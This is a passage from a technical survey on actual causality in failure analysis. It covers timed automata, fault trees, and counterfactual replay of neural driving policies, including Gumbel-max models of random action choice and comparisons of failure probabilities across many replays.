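Finkbeiner and colleagues treat each delay in a trace as a separate event. They model the system as a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and its traces alternate between delays and actions. They write the requirement as a formula in metric interval temporal logic (MITL), a form of metric temporal logic that does not allow single-instant time bounds such as "exactly 1.2 seconds later".

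To test a set of events, the method builds a new network that allows any other action or delay in place of those events and keeps the rest of the trace unchanged. A model checker then searches this network for a run without the failure. A single search covers the infinitely many possible delays.

In one example, two components must never be in a critical section at the same time, and each has to stay there for exactly three time units. The first enters after 1 unit and the second after 2, so they overlap. The method finds four actual causes: each component's decision to enter and its delay before entering. The first component's entry is not a but-for cause. If that component does something else at time 1, its next action, which originally took it out of the section, takes it in while the second component is still there. The entry still counts as an actual cause because the method allows a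 contingency that keeps the next action's original destination.

The method measures delays separately for each component, so a longer delay in one can move its action past an action of the other, and there is no need to test order separately. In the crash, the monitor fails after a delay of 40 seconds and the policy errs after a delay of 50. Extending the first delay to 60 seconds or shortening the second to 30 reverses the order and prevents the crash, so each delay is a cause, as are the two events. Unlike the order condition, this method handles the narrow reversal correctly, because the model includes the time the monitor needs.

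Checking a cause is EXPSPACE-complete in the size of the formula, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Checking whether a network satisfies an MITL formula is already that hard. The length of the trace matters too, because finding every cause may require testing a number of event sets that grows exponentially with it. Finkbeiner and colleagues tested a prototype on their own example and on Fischer's protocol, a standard benchmark in which processes use delays to take turns:

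| System | Components | Events in the trace | Actual causes | Time to find all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical section | 2 | 11 | 5 | 5 s |
| Critical section | 4 | 19 | 7 | 332 s |
| Fischer's protocol | 2 | 12 | 2 | 10 s |
| Fischer's protocol | 2 | 20 | 5 | 1,499 s |
| Fischer's protocol | 4 | 20 | 5 | 1,535 s |

The causes averaged one or two events. For Fischer's protocol, adding two components barely changed the running time, but adding eight events raised it from 10 seconds to 25 minutes. A 50-second drive at ten steps a second has 500 actions and 500 delays, so an analyst would have to reduce it to a few events before using this method.

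If the same actions and delays could also have led to a run without the failure, the method returns the empty set as the only cause. Suppose that on a wet road the same unsafe command only sometimes takes the car out of its lane. The model then contains a run with exactly the recorded actions and delays in which the car stays in its lane, so M and P no longer count as causes, however unlikely that run is.

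### Actual causes in fault trees

Fault trees have no delays to change, but analysts often use them after an accident. Caltais and colleagues (2026) work out which events in a fault tree are actual causes when the analyst knows which basic events occurred. Their results cover only static trees with AND and OR gates. For the tree "crash = M AND P", both M and P are causes of the crash at 50 seconds. Because the tree ignores order, it gives the same two causes for the reversed run, in which the car stops safely.

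The results do not carry over directly to dynamic gates, because they rely on the rule that a further failure never helps. A PAND gate breaks this rule, since an unsafe command before the monitor failed would have put the system in a safe state.

Even in a static tree, the answer can depend on how the analyst draws it. These two trees for the fish doorbell always give the same output:

- electricity fails OR (public fails AND operator fails)
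- (electricity fails OR public fails) AND (electricity fails OR operator fails)

Suppose the electricity and the public have failed but the operator has not. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, the public's failure is a cause in the second tree but not in the first. Caltais and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that a gate in the middle of a tree represents a real event, which might also occur for reasons the analyst has missed. An updated definition gives the same causes for both trees, but still gives different causes for some other equivalent trees. Halpern's modified version depends only on the tree's output, so equivalent trees always have the same causes.

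Under the modified version, a cause is a minimal set of failures whose repair would have prevented the top event. If all three doorbell failures have occurred, the causes are {electricity, public} and {electricity, operator}. (The paper's example gives {public, operator}, but repairing those two would not open the lock while the power is out.) These causes differ from the minimal cut sets, which are {electricity} and {public, operator}. Causes match minimal cut sets more closely under the other definitions, where, when all the events in a minimal cut set have occurred, each of them is a cause.

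The modified version is also the easiest to compute, because checking whether a given set is a cause takes polynomial time. The same problem is NP-complete under the other two definitions, so no known algorithm solves it quickly for every tree.

### Changing one event in a closed loop

All of these tests change one event and assume that the rest of the run either stays the same or follows from a model. Both assumptions may be false for a neural policy. If an analyst replaces the unsafe command at 50.0 seconds with a safe one, the change affects every later observation and action through the closed loop, and the new run can move steadily away from the recorded one. The choice of replacement also matters, because full braking might prevent the crash whatever caused it. A command close to the original is a better test.

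Removing M is simpler. A working monitor doesn't affect the car until it detects an unsafe command, so the policy receives the same images as in the real run up to 50.0 seconds.

For deterministic policies, the usual solution is to rerun the simulator. In their 2026 paper, Elimelech and colleagues explain the crashes of a simulated car that a neural network steers past obstacles. They remove some of the obstacles, rerun the network on the track, and check whether the same type of crash occurs. The type matters because a car that no longer swerves around one obstacle may hit another for a different reason. An explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all others are removed. But each obstacle is either present or absent for the whole run, so the method does not test the order or timing of events.

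In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) instead search a model of the system's states for actual causes. They applied the method to a neural network that drives a car up a mountain and to a lunar lander trained by reinforcement learning. Neither this method nor that of Elimelech and colleagues covers a policy that draws its actions at random. Elimelech and colleagues assume that only a change in the environment can change the run.

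### Replaying with the same random draws

If a policy samples its actions, a second run can differ from the first even when the analyst has changed nothing. One solution is to treat the random numbers as part of the situation and keep them fixed. Oberst and Sontag showed how to do this for choices among several options in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Their model draws a random number g for each option from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the option with the highest value of

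log(probability of the option) + g

Each option then occurs with exactly the probability assigned to it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses this form for both the policy's actions and the environment.

Suppose there was fog at 50.0 seconds, which raised the probability of an unsafe command from 0.0005 to 0.001, and that the random numbers were 7.5 for "unsafe" and 0.2 for "safe":

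| | Score for "unsafe" | Score for "safe" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fog | −6.9 + 7.5 = 0.6 | 0.2 | unsafe |
| Without fog | −7.6 + 7.5 = −0.1 | 0.2 | safe |

The fog is therefore a but-for cause of the unsafe command. If the first random number had been 8.5, the policy would have issued the command with or without the fog, and the fog would not have been a cause.

This works if the car logged its random numbers. If it logged only the action, the analyst has to infer them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) proves that any step the analyst leaves unchanged still replays exactly. For a changed step, the analyst gets only a probability. Given that the policy chose the unsafe command in fog, the probability that it would also have chosen it without fog is 0.0005/0.001, or 50 per cent.

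That figure depends on the Gumbel model. If the policy instead uses separate, independent random numbers for each possible image, the action in fog carries no information about the action without fog, and the probability is 0.05 per cent. Both models produce each action with the same frequency, so no amount of driving data can distinguish them. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) describes the same problem for state transitions. Engineers can resolve this ambiguity for the policy by reading the code that draws the actions, but they cannot do this for a pedestrian's decision whether to step into the road.

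### Comparing failure probabilities over many replays

One can instead let chance vary and compare how often the failure occurs with and without the event. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) adopt a definition by the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn. A cause must be able to occur together with the failure, and the failure must be less likely in every comparable situation without the cause. They argue that putting all the randomness into fixed outside variables limits what one can conclude when the system's own actions are random.

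In their example, a car trying to climb out of a valley has an equal chance of entering either of two states after its first move. The probability of entering the first state and then failing is 0.345, compared with 0.15 for the second, so they count the first state as a cause of failure. These figures include the chance of entering each state. Once in the first state, the car fails with probability 0.69, compared with 0.30 in the second. If the car entered the first state only one time in ten, the same calculation would give 0.069 and 0.27, and the more dangerous state would no longer count as a cause. For rare events such as unsafe commands, it is better to compare the probability of failure when the event has occurred with the probability when it has not.

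The two approaches address different questions about the crash. Suppose the drive was due to last 60 seconds, the policy has an independent 0.001 probability of issuing an unsafe command at each step, and a working monitor always stops the car in time.

| Question | Same random draws | Many replays |
|---|---|---|
| Did the monitor's failure cause the crash? | Yes. The policy errs at 50 s as before, but the brake engages. | Crash probability from 40 s onwards: 18% with the failure, 0% without |
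| Did the unsafe command cause the crash? | Yes, unless a later draw leads to another unsafe command. | Crash probability from 50 s onwards: 100% with the command, 9% without |
| Did the fog cause the unsafe command? | Yes, with the random numbers above. | Probability of the command: 0.1% with fog, 0.05% without |

Replaying the drive with the same random draws shows what would have prevented this particular crash, which is what an accident investigator needs. Many replays with new draws show how much an event raises the risk, which helps engineers decide what to improve. The two answers can conflict for the fog. If the random number had been 8.5, fog would have made no difference to this command, yet it would still double the risk on other drives.

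Replays also require a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run and restore the policy's memory and any actions still waiting in a chunk. Rare events take many replays to study. To distinguish a probability of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer needs roughly 23,000 replays with fog and as many without.
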